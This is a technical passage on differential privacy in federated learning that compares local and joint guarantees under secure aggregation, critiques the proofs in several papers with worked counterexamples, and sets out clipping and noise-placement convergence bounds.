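The factor of √N between the two guarantees also appears without secure aggregation. In *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026), each of m clients adds enough noise to be μ-GDP towards the server, and the finished algorithm is then μ/√m-GDP towards a third party. The guarantee towards the third party is stronger because it never sees the separate contributions, so every client's noise helps protect the others. Secure aggregation hides the separate contributions from the server too, so the same reasoning applies there.

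### What the accountant needs to know

A client that runs DP-SGD with standard software enters only its own noise into the accountant, because it has no information about the other clients' noise. In the example, it enters 0.5 and gets the local figure. That figure is correct for someone who sees the client's update, but it greatly overstates the privacy loss to someone who sees only the sum.

In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), each hospital clips at C = 1, adds noise with a multiplier of 0.5 or 1.0, and tracks its privacy budget with a moments accountant. The resulting guarantee is local and holds whatever happens to the updates after they leave the hospital.

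Calculating the joint ε requires entering the total noise of all contributing clients into the privacy accountant. Heikkilä calculated the effect when each client takes one step on a random 10% of its records, with enough noise for a local ε of 5 at δ = 0.00001. If only the average of the clients' models is visible, ε falls to 2.78 with two clients, 1.22 with five, and 0.64 with ten. The clients train the same way as before, and only what an outsider can see and the noise total entered into the accountant change.

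The joint figure is valid only if the clients agree on several things in advance:

- They need to know how many of them will contribute. If they choose their shares for 100 clients and only 25 updates reach the sum, the total noise is 2.5 and μ is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Dropouts and collusion between clients cause this problem in practice.
- They need a common clipping norm, noise level and learning rate, or at least reliable limits on them.
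- Each record must still belong to only one client, because removing two copies of Alice's record can move the sum by 2C.
- If they train on random batches, they should include each record with the same probability. Otherwise, as Heikkilä points out, the guarantee can differ from client to client.
- Every contributing client must add its share even if its random batch happens to be empty.

*SYNAPSE* (2026), a system for organisations that want to improve a language model's use of tools without pooling their records, meets the last requirement explicitly. Each of its five clients adds a noise share in every step, even when it has no records to contribute. Each share has standard deviation σC/√3 instead of σC/√5, so any three clients together supply the intended noise. When all five contribute, the standard deviation of the total noise is 1.29 times the intended value.

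However, the experiments with SYNAPSE only simulate the protection. One process holds all the records and adds the gradients in the clear, and the noise comes from public random seeds, so anyone could reproduce and subtract it. The results can indicate how much the joint noise reduces accuracy, but the published models and data have no privacy guarantee.

The joint guarantee also does not cover anything the clients reveal outside the sum. In *Counting on Dummies* (2026), whose clients also add normally distributed shares, the proof covers only the released totals. The scheme needs secure aggregation to hide the individual contributions, as well as a layer of anonymisation.

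### When clients use different settings

Clients with different hardware or data may want different settings, and this changes the guarantee in ways that no client can see for itself. Suppose client i clips at Cᵢ, adds noise with standard deviation sᵢ to its gradient sum and multiplies the result by its own learning rate γᵢ before sending it. The learning rate scales both the gradient and the noise. A record at client j can then move the total by at most γⱼCⱼ, and its privacy parameter is

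μⱼ = γⱼCⱼ / √(γ₁²s₁² + … + γ_N²s_N²).

The records of different clients now have different guarantees, so a single figure for the whole model must again be the largest one. Heikkilä's appendix does the same, using the largest scaled clipping norm as the sensitivity. But its last formula for the noise leaves out the learning rates, which the line before includes. If the first client has the highest learning rate, that formula overstates the noise and therefore the protection.

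Small changes to the example with 100 clients show how sensitive the guarantee is to each setting. The noise values in the table are in units of the common learning rate.

| Change | Noise in the sum | μ for the clients that changed | μ for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 0.2 |
| Ten clients add no noise | 4.74 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| One client clips at 5 and keeps its noise at 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
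| One client uses ten times the learning rate | 7.05 | 1.42 | 0.14 |

If a few clients add no noise, privacy hardly changes against someone who sees only the sum, because the sum doesn't depend on who added which part of the noise. But if those clients' individual updates leaked, no noise would protect them.

One client with a large learning rate is a more serious problem, because its gradients become ten times larger while the other clients' noise stays the same size and barely hides them. Its records have almost the same protection as if it had sent its update openly, where μ would be 2. The other 99 clients are slightly better protected because of the extra noise this client adds. An accountant that assumed common settings would still report μ = 0.2 for every client, which is seven times too low for the records most at risk.

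Under this formula, joining the sum never weakens a client's privacy guarantee. The denominator always includes the client's own noise, so μⱼ can't exceed Cⱼ/sⱼ, its value with local noise alone.

With one local step, the clients can avoid unequal learning rates by sending their noisy gradient sums and letting the server apply a single rate to the total. Unequal weights can also arise if each client divides its noisy sum by its own number of records before sending it. A client with 100 records then weights each record ten times as heavily as a client with 1,000 does, which has the same effect on privacy as a tenfold learning rate. The clients can avoid this by all dividing by the same number.

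### DDP-SA: a joint system with a local guarantee

DDP-SA, the system in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, combines client noise with secure aggregation and takes one local step per round. It replaces the pairwise masks described earlier with several intermediate servers. A round works like this:

1. Each client computes a gradient for each of its records at the current global model and clips it to a threshold Δ. The length is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, not the usual Euclidean length.
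2. The client adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε and divides by its number of records. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, and noise from it can give a guarantee with δ = 0.
3. The client rounds the result to ten decimal places and splits it into random numbers that add up to it modulo a large prime. It sends one of these secret shares to each intermediate server.
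4. Each intermediate server adds up the shares it has received from all clients and passes on the total.
5. The main server adds these totals, which gives it the sum of the noisy gradients, and updates the global model.

An attacker has to control all the intermediate servers, or watch all the connections to them, to recover a client's noisy gradient. The experiments used three of these servers.

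The task was very simple. A model with three parameters had to learn from 10,000 pairs of random numbers to add the two numbers in each pair, plus 1. Without noise, R², the share of the variation in the answers that the model explains, was 0.9999. With noise at ε = 0.1 per round, it was 0.9666 for DDP-SA and 0.9357 for a version that sent the noisy gradients without secure aggregation. Training took 203 minutes for DDP-SA, 172 minutes for the version without secure aggregation, and 112 minutes without any protection.

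Secure aggregation probably doesn't explain the better accuracy. Both versions clip to the same threshold, add the same amount of noise, use the same optimiser and average the noisy gradients on the server. Secure aggregation changes who can see the individual gradients, but apart from rounding it can't change their sum. Random variation between runs or some unreported difference is a more likely explanation. For secure aggregation to improve accuracy, each client would have to add less noise because the others add some too, but DDP-SA's clients always add the full amount.

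In line with this design, the privacy proof first shows that each client's noisy gradient satisfies local differential privacy, then treats everything the servers do as post-processing. The local guarantee therefore also applies to the sum, and the proof does not use the other clients' noise to strengthen it. The system is called "distributed" only because the clients add the noise themselves.

With Laplace noise and δ = 0, no proof can give the sum a smaller worst-case ε than a single client's noise gives, because in the far tails the probability density of a sum of Laplace variables falls at the same exponential rate as that of a single one. The other clients' noise lowers ε only if the guarantee allows a small δ. Unlike normal noise, Laplace noise also cannot be split into smaller shares of the same type. To get Laplace noise in the total, each client would have to add the difference of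 two gamma-distributed random numbers, a construction that *SoK* lists.

The ε of 0.1 also covers only one round, and DDP-SA needed 2,436. By the advanced composition theorem, which the same work uses for long runs, the total ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 49, so a full training run has almost no formal protection even on this easy task.

To improve the accuracy, the same three researchers later let each client choose a new clipping threshold for every layer of the network in every round (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026, *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*). The threshold is the median length of the client's own gradients, and the noise shrinks with it. On the same task, R² rose from 0.9666 to 0.9996 and the number of rounds fell from 2,436 to 2,270.

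This version has a gap in its privacy proof. The proof treats each threshold as fixed, but the client computes the threshold from its private records. Removing Alice's record can therefore change the threshold, which changes how much the client clips every other gradient above it. For example, if a client has 1,000 records and its threshold, the median gradient norm, moves by 1%, about 500 clipped gradients each change by 1% of the threshold. The sum can then move by about five times the threshold, while the noise is calibrated for a change of one threshold. To repair the proof, Wei and colleagues would have to choose the thresholds with differential privacy or without using the data.

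Separate thresholds also make a joint guarantee harder to calculate. The calculation needs the largest threshold and the total noise, but each client keeps its own threshold secret, so neither the server nor any client has the numbers to do it.

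## Does the joint guarantee survive several local steps?

The previous section's proof of the joint guarantee requires every client to compute its gradients at a model the server already knows. From the second local step on, each client computes them at a local model that nobody else has seen. Heikkilä nevertheless published a proof that the other clients' noise still counts in full toward the guarantee, however many steps the clients take before the server sums their updates. If the proof were correct, clients could communicate less without losing the benefit of joint noise.

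The joint guarantee holds with one local step per round, and with any number of steps if clients clip and noise only the finished update. If clients add noise at each of several steps, Heikkilä's proof has a gap, and a small example with two local steps shows that the result can fail badly. In that case, a joint bound that covers every dataset is much weaker than Heikkilä's.

### Heikkilä's theorem

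Heikkilä describes two unattractive options for clients that want record-level privacy. They can take one local step per round and split the noise among themselves, which requires a lot of communication. They can also take many steps and each add enough noise for a local guarantee, which lowers accuracy. Treating the whole round as one release doesn't help much. One record's clipped gradient has length at most C in each of S local steps, so its gradients can sum to length SC, and the noise would have to grow in proportion to S.

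The theorem covers a round in which N clients start from the global model and each take S steps of DP-SGD on their own records. At every step, each client adds a noise share with standard deviation σC/√N. After the last step, secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates. Under the theorem, the accountant may treat this as if the server had received S separate sums, one per local step, each containing the noisy gradients of all N clients. Each of these sums carries noise of σC. With normal noise and full batches, the round would therefore satisfy Gaussian differential privacy with

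μ = √S/σ.

For the 100 clients of the previous section, with σ = 5, two local steps would give μ = 0.28, compared with 0.2 for one step.

The theorem assumes that no record belongs to two clients, that all clients take the same number of steps with the same learning rate and clipping norm, and that the aggregation reveals only the sum. It also assumes that each local step is private with respect to the client's records for any value of the step's auxiliary inputs, such as the current local model. A DP-SGD step meets this condition.

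To allow for other kinds of noise, Heikkilä defines a sum-dominating mechanism, a single mechanism that loses at least as much privacy as the clients' summed outputs. A privacy accountant can therefore use it in place of the sum. The comparison uses the hockey-stick divergence, which gives the smallest δ for which the (ε, δ) inequality holds at a given ε. With Gaussian noise, the sum-dominating mechanism is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C and the combined variance of all clients' noise. Some integer-valued noise also works, such as Skellam noise, because the sum of Skellam variables is also Skellam.

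The proof has three steps:

1. Find a sum-dominating mechanism for each local step. By a composition theorem of Zhu, Dong and Wang (2022), these S mechanisms together lose at least as much privacy as the S sums together. This is Lemma 4.4.
2. Adding up the S sums is post-processing, so their total has the same guarantee. This is Lemma 4.5.
3. The total is the same whether one adds over clients or over steps first. Multiplied by −γ, where γ is the learning rate, it equals the sum of the clients' updates, which therefore has the same guarantee.

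Heikkilä remarks that the resulting ε may be larger than necessary, as in ordinary DP-SGD accounting, because the accounting covers S separate sums while the server sees only their total.

### The local model that nobody released

Lemma 4.5 is correct. If the S sums together had the stated guarantee, their total would have it too. The problem is in the composition meant to establish the guarantee for the S sums.

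Under adaptive composition, one step can influence the next only through outputs that the observer also sees. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses adaptive composition for its own privacy accounting.

Heikkilä's local steps are linked through each client's local model. Client 1 computes its second gradient at the local model that its own first noisy gradient produced. The observer in the proof sees only the sum of all clients' first noisy gradients, so it cannot work out client 1's model. Heikkilä argues that this does not matter because every step is private for any auxiliary value, and so "the auxiliary values do not affect the DP guarantees".

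But privacy for any fixed auxiliary value only compares two runs that have reached the same local model. It limits what Alice's record adds in the current step, but not how her record affects the other records' gradients by having already changed the client's model. In ordinary DP-SGD, the privacy loss counted for the earlier release covers this effect. In the example with 100 clients, Heikkilä's accountant computes the privacy loss for a first release with noise of 5, while the model that carries Alice's influence into the second step contains only client 1's noise of 0.5.

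### A counterexample with two steps

This example is an original calculation, not a published result, but readers can check each number by hand. The same 100 clients each take two local steps on their full data with learning rate γ. As before, C = 1, the total noise is 5 per step, and each client's noise share is 0.5.

The model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Client 1 holds Alice's record, which has loss −u and gradient (−1, 0), so each step on it raises u by γ. Client 1 also holds 1,000 other records, each with loss v·h(u). The function h is −1 when u is below γ/2 and 1 when u is above it, and it switches so steeply that u almost never lands in between. Outside the switch, each of these records has gradient (0, h(u)). These gradients all have length 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The other 99 clients have zero gradients but still add their noise.

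The round then goes as follows:

1. At u = 0, the 1,000 records each have the gradient (0, −1), and client 1's first step raises v to about 1,000γ. If Alice's record is present, u moves to about γ, and otherwise it stays near 0. In both cases client 1's noise shifts u by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5γ.
2. Client 1 computes its second gradient at this new model. If u is above γ/2, the 1,000 records push v back down to about 0. If u is below γ/2, they push it up to about 2,000γ.
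3. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates. The noise of all clients over both steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 7γ in v, which is tiny next to the gap of 2,000γ. The server can see which side of γ/2 client 1's u was on after the first step.

With Alice's record, u is centred on γ, one standard deviation above the threshold, so it exceeds the threshold in 84% of runs. Without her record, u is centred on 0, one standard deviation below the threshold, and exceeds it in 16% of runs. A server that guesses "Alice is present" whenever v is near 0 therefore detects her in 84% of the runs that include her record and raises a false alarm in 16% of those that don't.

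Heikkilä's theorem gives μ = 0.28 for this round. At that μ, an attacker who accepts 16% false alarms can detect Alice at most 24% of the time. The (ε, δ) inequality fails too. With δ = 0.00001, μ = 0.28 corresponds to ε ≈ 1.06, so apart from δ, no outcome should be more than about 2.9 times as likely with her record as without it. The high side, which occurs 16% of the time without her record, should then occur at most 46% of the time with it.

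The example satisfies every premise of the theorem. The records are disjoint, the clients share all their settings, the aggregation is perfect, and each step is private for any fixed local model. The conclusion is therefore false in general, and no proof can establish the theorem as stated.

Aggregating after the first step would remove the problem. Suppose the server applied the first sum to the global model with the same learning rate γ and sent the result back before the second step. Client 1 would continue from a model whose u has noise of 5γ instead of 0.5γ. Client 1 would land on the high side in 54% of runs with Alice's record and 46% without, which is well within the limit for μ = 0.28.

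The failure gets worse as more clients join. For a fixed total noise, the theorem gives the same μ for any number of clients. But each client adds less noise as the number of clients grows, and only client 1's own noise hides Alice's effect on client 1's local model.

| Clients | Noise share per client | False alarms | Alice detected | Most that μ = 0.28 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 31% | 69% | 41% |
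| 100 | 0.5 | 16% | 84% | 24% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The theorem still fails when batches are random. Suppose there are 10,000 clients and each step uses a random 1% of the records. Client 1 now holds 100,000 records besides Alice's instead of 1,000, so each batch still contains about 1,000 of them. Alice's record is in the first batch 1% of the time, and in those runs the sum almost always reveals that her record is there. Without her record, that outcome practically never happens. For any moderate ε, δ would therefore have to be about 0.01, a thousand times the usual 0.00001.

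Noise scaled to SC, the simple approach that Heikkilä wanted to improve on, isn't safe either. Alice's own gradients add up to a length of 2, but her record can change the sum of the updates by about 2,000γ, because it changes the gradients of 1,000 other records in the second step. If client 1 trained without noise and added its share of the noise only at the end, u would be exactly γ with her record and 0 without it, and the server could tell the two cases apart almost every time.

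The same oversight affects an extension in Heikkilä's appendix that lets clients take different numbers of steps. If one client takes twice as many steps as another, at half the clipping norm, Heikkilä merges its steps into pairs and counts the noise of only one step in each pair. The appendix gives each pair sensitivity C because two gradients of length C/2 cannot add up to more than C. That bounds Alice's own two gradients, but not the change in the other records' gradients between the two steps.

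### Earlier versions of the same argument

Heikkilä's theorem extends a result for normal noise from *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut, 2022) to other kinds of noise. In that paper, clients send updates without secure aggregation, and the privacy analysis considers both a server that sees each client's update and a third party that sees only the global models. The third party sees what a server behind secure aggregation would see, so the question about local steps is the same.

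Each round, a fraction l of the M clients takes part, and each of them takes K local steps on random batches containing a fraction s of its records. The proof in their appendix bounds the privacy loss for a third party in three stages:

1. A client's K noisy steps compose. For a noise multiplier σ_g, the Rényi loss of order α is on the order of K·s²·(α + 1)/σ_g², using only the client's own noise.
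2. The server averages the updates of the lM participating clients. Averaging divides one record's influence by lM and the variance of the noise by lM as well. The square of the influence therefore falls lM times as much as the variance, so Noble and colleagues divide the loss by lM.
3. Random selection of clients reduces the loss further, and composition over T rounds gives the total.

Stage 1 is sound. Stage 2 is also sound for K = 1, when it is the previous section's addition of noise shares. For larger K, it treats the client's whole sequence of steps as a single release in which Alice's influence has a fixed size. Without approximations, the bound counts K steps, each with lM times the variance of a single client's noise. This is the accounting in Heikkilä's theorem, so the counterexample applies here too. The composition across rounds in stage 3 does not have this problem, because every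 client starts the next round from a global model that the third party has already seen.

Noble and colleagues also state a guarantee towards the server. This gap doesn't affect that guarantee, which uses each client's own noise and doesn't divide by lM. Its ε is larger than the third-party ε by a factor of √(M/l), partly because the server, unlike a third party, knows which clients took part. With 100 clients and 20 per round, as in their experiments on synthetic data, the factor is about 22. Under the high-privacy approximations in their theorem, leaving out the disputed division multiplies the third-party ε by about √(lM), or 4.5 in this case.

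Noble and colleagues' algorithm, DP-SCAFFOLD, carries more private information from one round to the next. Each client keeps a control variate, an average of its recent noisy gradients, which it uses to correct its local steps when clients hold very different data. Noble and colleagues prove that the control variates add no privacy loss towards the server, because the server already knows each client's value. They write that the proof for a third party is similar, but a third party sees only the average of the control variates. A client's own control variate can influence the points at which it computes later gradients, so the proof for the server doesn't apply to a third party.

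Truex and colleagues proposed in 2019 to combine several local steps with noise scaled to all clients. Heikkilä notes that their paper doesn't give the privacy proof this method needs, a point Malekzadeh and colleagues had made in 2021, before either theorem appeared. Heikkilä's theorem was meant to provide such a proof.

Heikkilä's theorem appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2025. The preprint record lists no revision after that month and no correction, and the ML Anthology entry lists no reply. Researchers still cite the earlier bound of Noble and colleagues. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of known guarantees without questioning it. The accuracy gains that both Heikkilä and Noble and colleagues report for longer local training depend on this accounting, because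 it determines how much noise the clients add for a given ε.

### Guarantees that do hold

With one local step per round, the joint guarantee holds as the previous section describes. With update-level noise, it also holds for any number of local steps. Each client trains without noise, clips its finished update to length C, adds its noise share and sends the result. Because clipping comes after all local training, removing a whole client changes the sum by at most C for a fixed global model, whatever the client computed locally. With total noise of 5 and C = 1, this gives μ = 0.2 for the client as a whole. Removing only Alice's record replaces client 1's update with another vector of length at most C. This can change the sum by up to 2C, so μ = 0.4 for a single record.

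Sun and colleagues prove a related bound for clients that take K local steps without noise and then add noise once. They don't clip the finished update. Instead, they limit the whole gradient of each step to length C, so replacing a record can change the client's update by at most 2γKC. If each of m clients adds noise with standard deviation τ to its parameters, their bound for one round is

μ = 2γKC / (√m·τ).

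The √m benefit comes from the other clients' noise, but μ grows in proportion to K. The proof doesn't cover noise added at every local step, and it doesn't fix the theorems above.

The local guarantee, as explained earlier, holds whatever the number of steps and extends to the global model. For S steps with noise share σC/√N, it is μ = √(S·N)/σ. Liu and colleagues use this safe form of accounting. They charge all local steps at the client's own noise and count the server's averaging only as post-processing, with no reduction for the number of clients. They do credit random participation. If each client takes part in a round with probability λ, the Rényi loss ρ that a third party sees in that round falls to

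ln(1 − λ + λ·e^((α − 1)ρ)) / (α − 1).

For small losses this is roughly λρ. The reduction depends on the observer not knowing which clients took part, but a server that selects the clients knows which ones did, and secure aggregation doesn't hide it.

Joint noise can still give a valid, smaller bound on the privacy loss from the last local step. This bound, like the counterexample, is an original calculation. Suppose an observer sees every noisy gradient that each client computes in steps 1 to S − 1, and then only the sum of all clients' noisy gradients in step S. The observer can compute the sum of the updates from this information, so any guarantee against this observer also holds against the server.

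For a fixed global model, the other clients' gradients don't depend on Alice's record, so revealing them costs her nothing. Client 1's noisy gradients in the first S − 1 steps cost μ = √N/σ each. By step S, the observer knows every client's local model, and the sum can only change by Alice's own clipped gradient, which has length at most C. The noise of all N clients hides it, because nobody has used or revealed that noise before. The last step therefore costs only 1/σ, and composition gives

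μ = √((S − 1)·N + 1) / σ.

For two steps in the example with 100 clients, the bound is μ = √(2² + 0.2²) = 2.01, or an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.00001. No bound that holds for every dataset can be much lower, because at a 16% false alarm rate the server in the counterexample reaches a detection rate of 84.1%, and a μ of 2.01 allows at most 84.4%.

The table compares this bound with the local guarantee and Heikkilä's theorem for one round, with 100 clients and σ = 5.

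| Local steps | Local guarantee | Safe joint bound | Heikkilä's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.01 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 6.00 | 0.63 |

With one local step, the safe joint bound is a tenth of the local bound. With ten steps, it is only 5% below the local bound, so secure aggregation adds very little to the formal guarantee. To reach μ = 0.28 with two steps under the safe bound, each client would need noise of about 3.6 at each step instead of 0.5. The local guarantee alone would require noise of 5.

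When batches are sampled at random, the usual privacy amplification by subsampling can reduce the same per-step privacy losses, which are calculated from the client's own noise for every step except the last. The losses compose over several rounds as before.

### Smooth losses and small learning rates

The counterexample uses a loss that nobody would choose for a real model. A shift in u of less than γ reverses the gradients of 1,000 records. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so the counterexample refutes the theorem, but it doesn't show that ordinary training leaks as much.

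The theorem's figure is correct if gradients don't depend on the model. In that case, Alice's record can shift the sum of gradients by at most SC over S steps, the total noise has standard deviation √S·σC, and the ratio of this maximum shift to the noise is √S/σ. The gap arises because gradients change as the model is updated, so it should shrink when they change slowly.

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose that moving the model by some distance changes each record's gradient by at most L times that distance, and that client 1 holds n records besides Alice's. Fix client 1's noise and compare its training with and without her record. After the first step, the two local models differ by at most γC. In the second step, each other record's gradient therefore differs by at most LγC, and their sum by at most nLγC. Clipping doesn't increase these differences. Writing a for γnL, the difference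 between the two finished updates after S steps is at most

γC·((1 + a)^S − 1)/a.

With a = 0.1, this limit is 2.1γC after two steps and 15.9γC after ten, compared with 2γC and 10γC from Alice's gradients alone. In the counterexample, L is so large that the limit is useless.

Once the difference between the updates is small, the other clients' noise can hide it. The noise of the other 99 clients in the last step alone adds up to almost 5γ, which suggests a μ of about 2.1/5 = 0.42 for two steps. That is more than the theorem's 0.28 but much less than the safe bound of 2.01. This estimate is a sketch for full batches, not a published theorem.

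Even with very smooth losses, the theorem's figure can be slightly too low. Suppose Alice's loss is still −u, but client 1's other records have the loss −(L/2)·u², with a = 0.1 and γ small enough that clipping has no effect. These records amplify any movement of u by a tenth. After two steps, Alice's record has moved the sum by 2.1γ and the total noise is about 7.08γ, so the true μ is 0.297, while the theorem gives 0.283. This 5% error is far smaller than the one in the first counterexample.

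A result by Sun and colleagues supports the same conclusion for noise added after the last step. They prove that K local steps at a constant learning rate γ can increase the initial distance between two copies of the global model in a round by at most a factor of (1 + γL)^K, and they use this to limit how much differences grow from round to round. Their analysis also requires L-smooth losses, and they don't treat noise at every step.

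A trainer rarely knows L for a neural network. Many networks use rectified linear units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so their gradients can also jump and no finite L covers them. Clients could measure how sensitive their gradients are on their own data, but the result would describe only one dataset and one training path. A small learning rate and a large joint noise level may well keep the real leakage close to Heikkilä's figure, but if an accountant reports that figure as (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the guarantee can be false.

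### Averaging models that were trained separately

Heikkilä also applies the theorem outside federated learning. Suppose several organisations fine-tune the same public model on their own data, each with DP-SGD, and then average the resulting models. This is a single federated round with many local steps. If the theorem held, the guarantee against anyone who saw only the averaged model would be much stronger than the guarantee each organisation had on its own.

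Heikkilä calculated the size of this effect without training any models. For each length of local training, Heikkilä chose Skellam noise that gave every separate model ε = 5. This took a noise multiplier of 0.69 for one step (the case in the previous section), 0.90 for one epoch (a full pass through the data, or about ten steps), and 1.18 for five epochs. The table shows the resulting ε for the averaged model.

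| Local training | 1 party | 2 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties | Do the figures hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5.0 | 2.78 | 1.22 | 0.64 | Yes |
| One epoch | 5.0 | 2.61 | 1.19 | 0.72 | Only for 1 party |
| Five epochs | 5.0 | 2.85 | 1.55 | 1.03 | Only for 1 party |

The row for one step is unaffected, as long as the parties start from a model that doesn't depend on their private data. The first column holds in every row because it is the local guarantee. The other figures in the lower two rows rely on the disputed composition.

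Those figures matter in practice because fine-tuning takes more than one step. The safe joint bound uses each party's own noise for about nine of the ten steps after one epoch, and for about 49 of 50 after five epochs. Ten parties that average their models after five epochs can therefore claim an ε only slightly below 5, instead of 1.03.

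## Where should the noise go, and what does that do to convergence?

A client that takes several local steps can add noise at every step or only once, to its finished update. The joint guarantee covers update-level noise for any number of steps but fully covers per-step noise only when there is a single step, so update-level noise looks better on privacy alone. The placement also affects how good the model gets, because per-step noise disturbs local training and update-level noise has to hide a client's whole contribution at once.

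Most theoretical work on this trade-off studies convergence, meaning how close training gets to a model where the gradient averaged over all clients is zero, and how many rounds that takes.

### The two algorithms side by side

Both algorithms are variants of federated averaging. The server does the same thing in each, and only the client's part of the round differs.

| | Per-step noise | Update-level noise |
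|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | Copy the global model w | Copy the global model w |
| Each of the S local steps | Compute every record's gradient, clip each to length C, sum them, add noise, move the local model | Compute the ordinary batch gradient, move the local model |
| After the last step | Subtract w | Subtract w, clip the difference to length C, add noise |
| Noise draws per round | S | 1 |
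| What C limits | One record's effect on one step, at a fixed local model | Everything the client contributes to the round |

With per-step noise, the client computes every gradient after the first at a model that already contains noise, and the noise accumulates with each step. Take the earlier example of 100 clients with C = 1 and a noise share of 0.5, and suppose the model has a million parameters. After ten steps with learning rate γ, the noise has moved the local model by about 0.5 × √(10 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1,580γ. If each batch has 1,000 records, the clipped gradients can move it at most 10,000γ over those steps, and usually move it much less because they point in different directions. Noise large enough for a local guarantee of the same strength would move the model by about 15,800γ, so most of the local path would be random.

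The damage from noise depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the learning rate is small enough, each gradient step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a fixed factor below 1. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* uses this property to show that the effect of noise added s steps earlier is multiplied by at most the s-th power of that factor. With a factor of 0.9, at most about 12% of the noise's effect remains after 20 steps, and the variance of the accumulated noise never exceeds 5.3 times that of one step. Neural network losses are not convex, and early noise can send the client towards a different solution.

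Adding noise to the update rather than to each gradient step keeps local training noise-free. The client trains in the ordinary way, so it doesn't need to compute per-record gradients. But clipping limits the whole update, which may combine thousands of gradients, to length C, and the noise must be large enough to hide the entire update.

### How clipping can stop training short

Clipping can prevent convergence to the optimum even without noise. Suppose three clients share a single parameter x and have losses (x − 6)²/2, x²/2 and x²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 2, where the gradients −4, 2 and 2 sum to zero. If each client clips its gradient to C = 1, the gradients there become −1, 1 and 1, so x moves away from 2. It settles at x = 0.5, where the clipped gradients are −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Taking smaller steps or more of them doesn't help. With C = 2, x settles at 1, and it reaches 2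 only if C is at least 4.

Clipping the finished update avoids this problem if the local steps are small. Starting at x = 2, the first client moves towards 6 and the other two towards 0. After S steps with learning rate γ, the first client has moved at most 4γS. If γS is at most 1/4, no update is longer than 1, so clipping changes nothing and the updates cancel as they should.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Analysis of Per-Sample and Per-Update Clipping in Federated Learning*, proved that both effects hold in general. Their bounds use the following quantities:

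- v² is the variance of a batch gradient around the client's full gradient.
- ζ² limits how much the clients' full gradients differ from their average, as a mean squared distance.
- L limits how fast gradients change as the model moves.
- F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss.

For N clients, T rounds and clipping at every local step, the smallest expected gradient length during training is, up to constant factors, at most

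F₀/(γCST) + √(F₀/(γST)) + √(γL(v² + ζ²)/N) + γL·min(S√(v² + ζ²), C) + min(v + ζ, (v² + ζ²)/C).

A small learning rate and enough steps make the first four terms as small as desired. The last term does not depend on γ, S or T, so training is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of that size around a point with zero gradient. Li and colleagues give examples with one local step in which the error is that large. Only a larger C shrinks the neighbourhood, but it also requires more privacy noise.

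If the clients clip the update instead, they use a local learning rate γ, and the server multiplies the average update by its own rate γₛ. If C is at least on the order of γ(√S·v + Sζ) and γₛ is at least 2√N, the bound is

√(F₀/(γγₛST)) + SLγζ + √(γγₛSL/N)·(v/√S + ζ) + F₀/(Cγₛ T) + γ(v² + Sζ²)/C.

The last term is again the clipping error, but now it contains γ, so small local steps can make it as small as desired. Smaller steps require more rounds, though the server can avoid some of them by raising γₛ. If γ is too large for the condition on C, update clipping also converges only to a neighbourhood of size v/√S + ζ.

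Li and colleagues clip the gradient of the whole batch at each local step, while DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately. The two methods clip identically only when a batch contains one record, the case their privacy result covers. In DP-SGD, larger batches don't reduce the clipping error, because the averaging comes after the clipping. When the first bound is applied to DP-SGD, v in its last term should therefore be the spread of single-record gradients, which can be far larger than that of batch gradients.

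Li and colleagues also counted the rounds each method needs, without privacy noise, to reduce the gradient length to 0.18 on an image-classification task. In the hardest setting, each client held images of only one class.

| Method | Clipping norm | Rounds with 1 local step | Rounds with 7 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each step | 1.5 | Target not reached | Target not reached |
| Clip each step | 2.12 | 407 | Target not reached |
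| Clip each step | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Clip the update | 0.15 | 163 | 802 |
| Clip the update | 0.6 | 40 | 48 |
| No clipping | – | 30 | 34 |

When the clients had similar data, with five classes each, seven local steps cut the number of rounds from 52 to 7 with per-step clipping at 1.5, and from 79 to 19 with update clipping at 0.15. Extra local steps saved no communication when each client had a single class.

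More recent algorithms try to remove the clipping error directly. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) combines clipping with error feedback, a technique that corrects in later steps for what compression or clipping has removed. Its algorithm converges however much the clients' data differ, and has a local privacy guarantee. According to the paper, the convergence proofs for earlier private methods, including DP-SCAFFOLD, require bounded gradients or bounded differences between clients. The neighbourhood that Li and colleagues found therefore comes from plain per-step clipping, and a better algorithm can avoid it.

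### What the noise adds to the bounds

Li and colleagues then add noise, with each client adding enough for its own local guarantee. With per-step noise, the variance needed for a fixed ε grows in proportion to the total number of steps, ST. When the gradient variance and client differences are small, the best error that their analysis gives is proportional to

d·log(1/δ)/(N·n²·ε²),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of records of the smallest client. Training reaches this error after about N·n²·ε²/(d·log(1/δ)) rounds. S appears in neither formula, so a client that takes ten local steps per round does ten times the work without saving any rounds.

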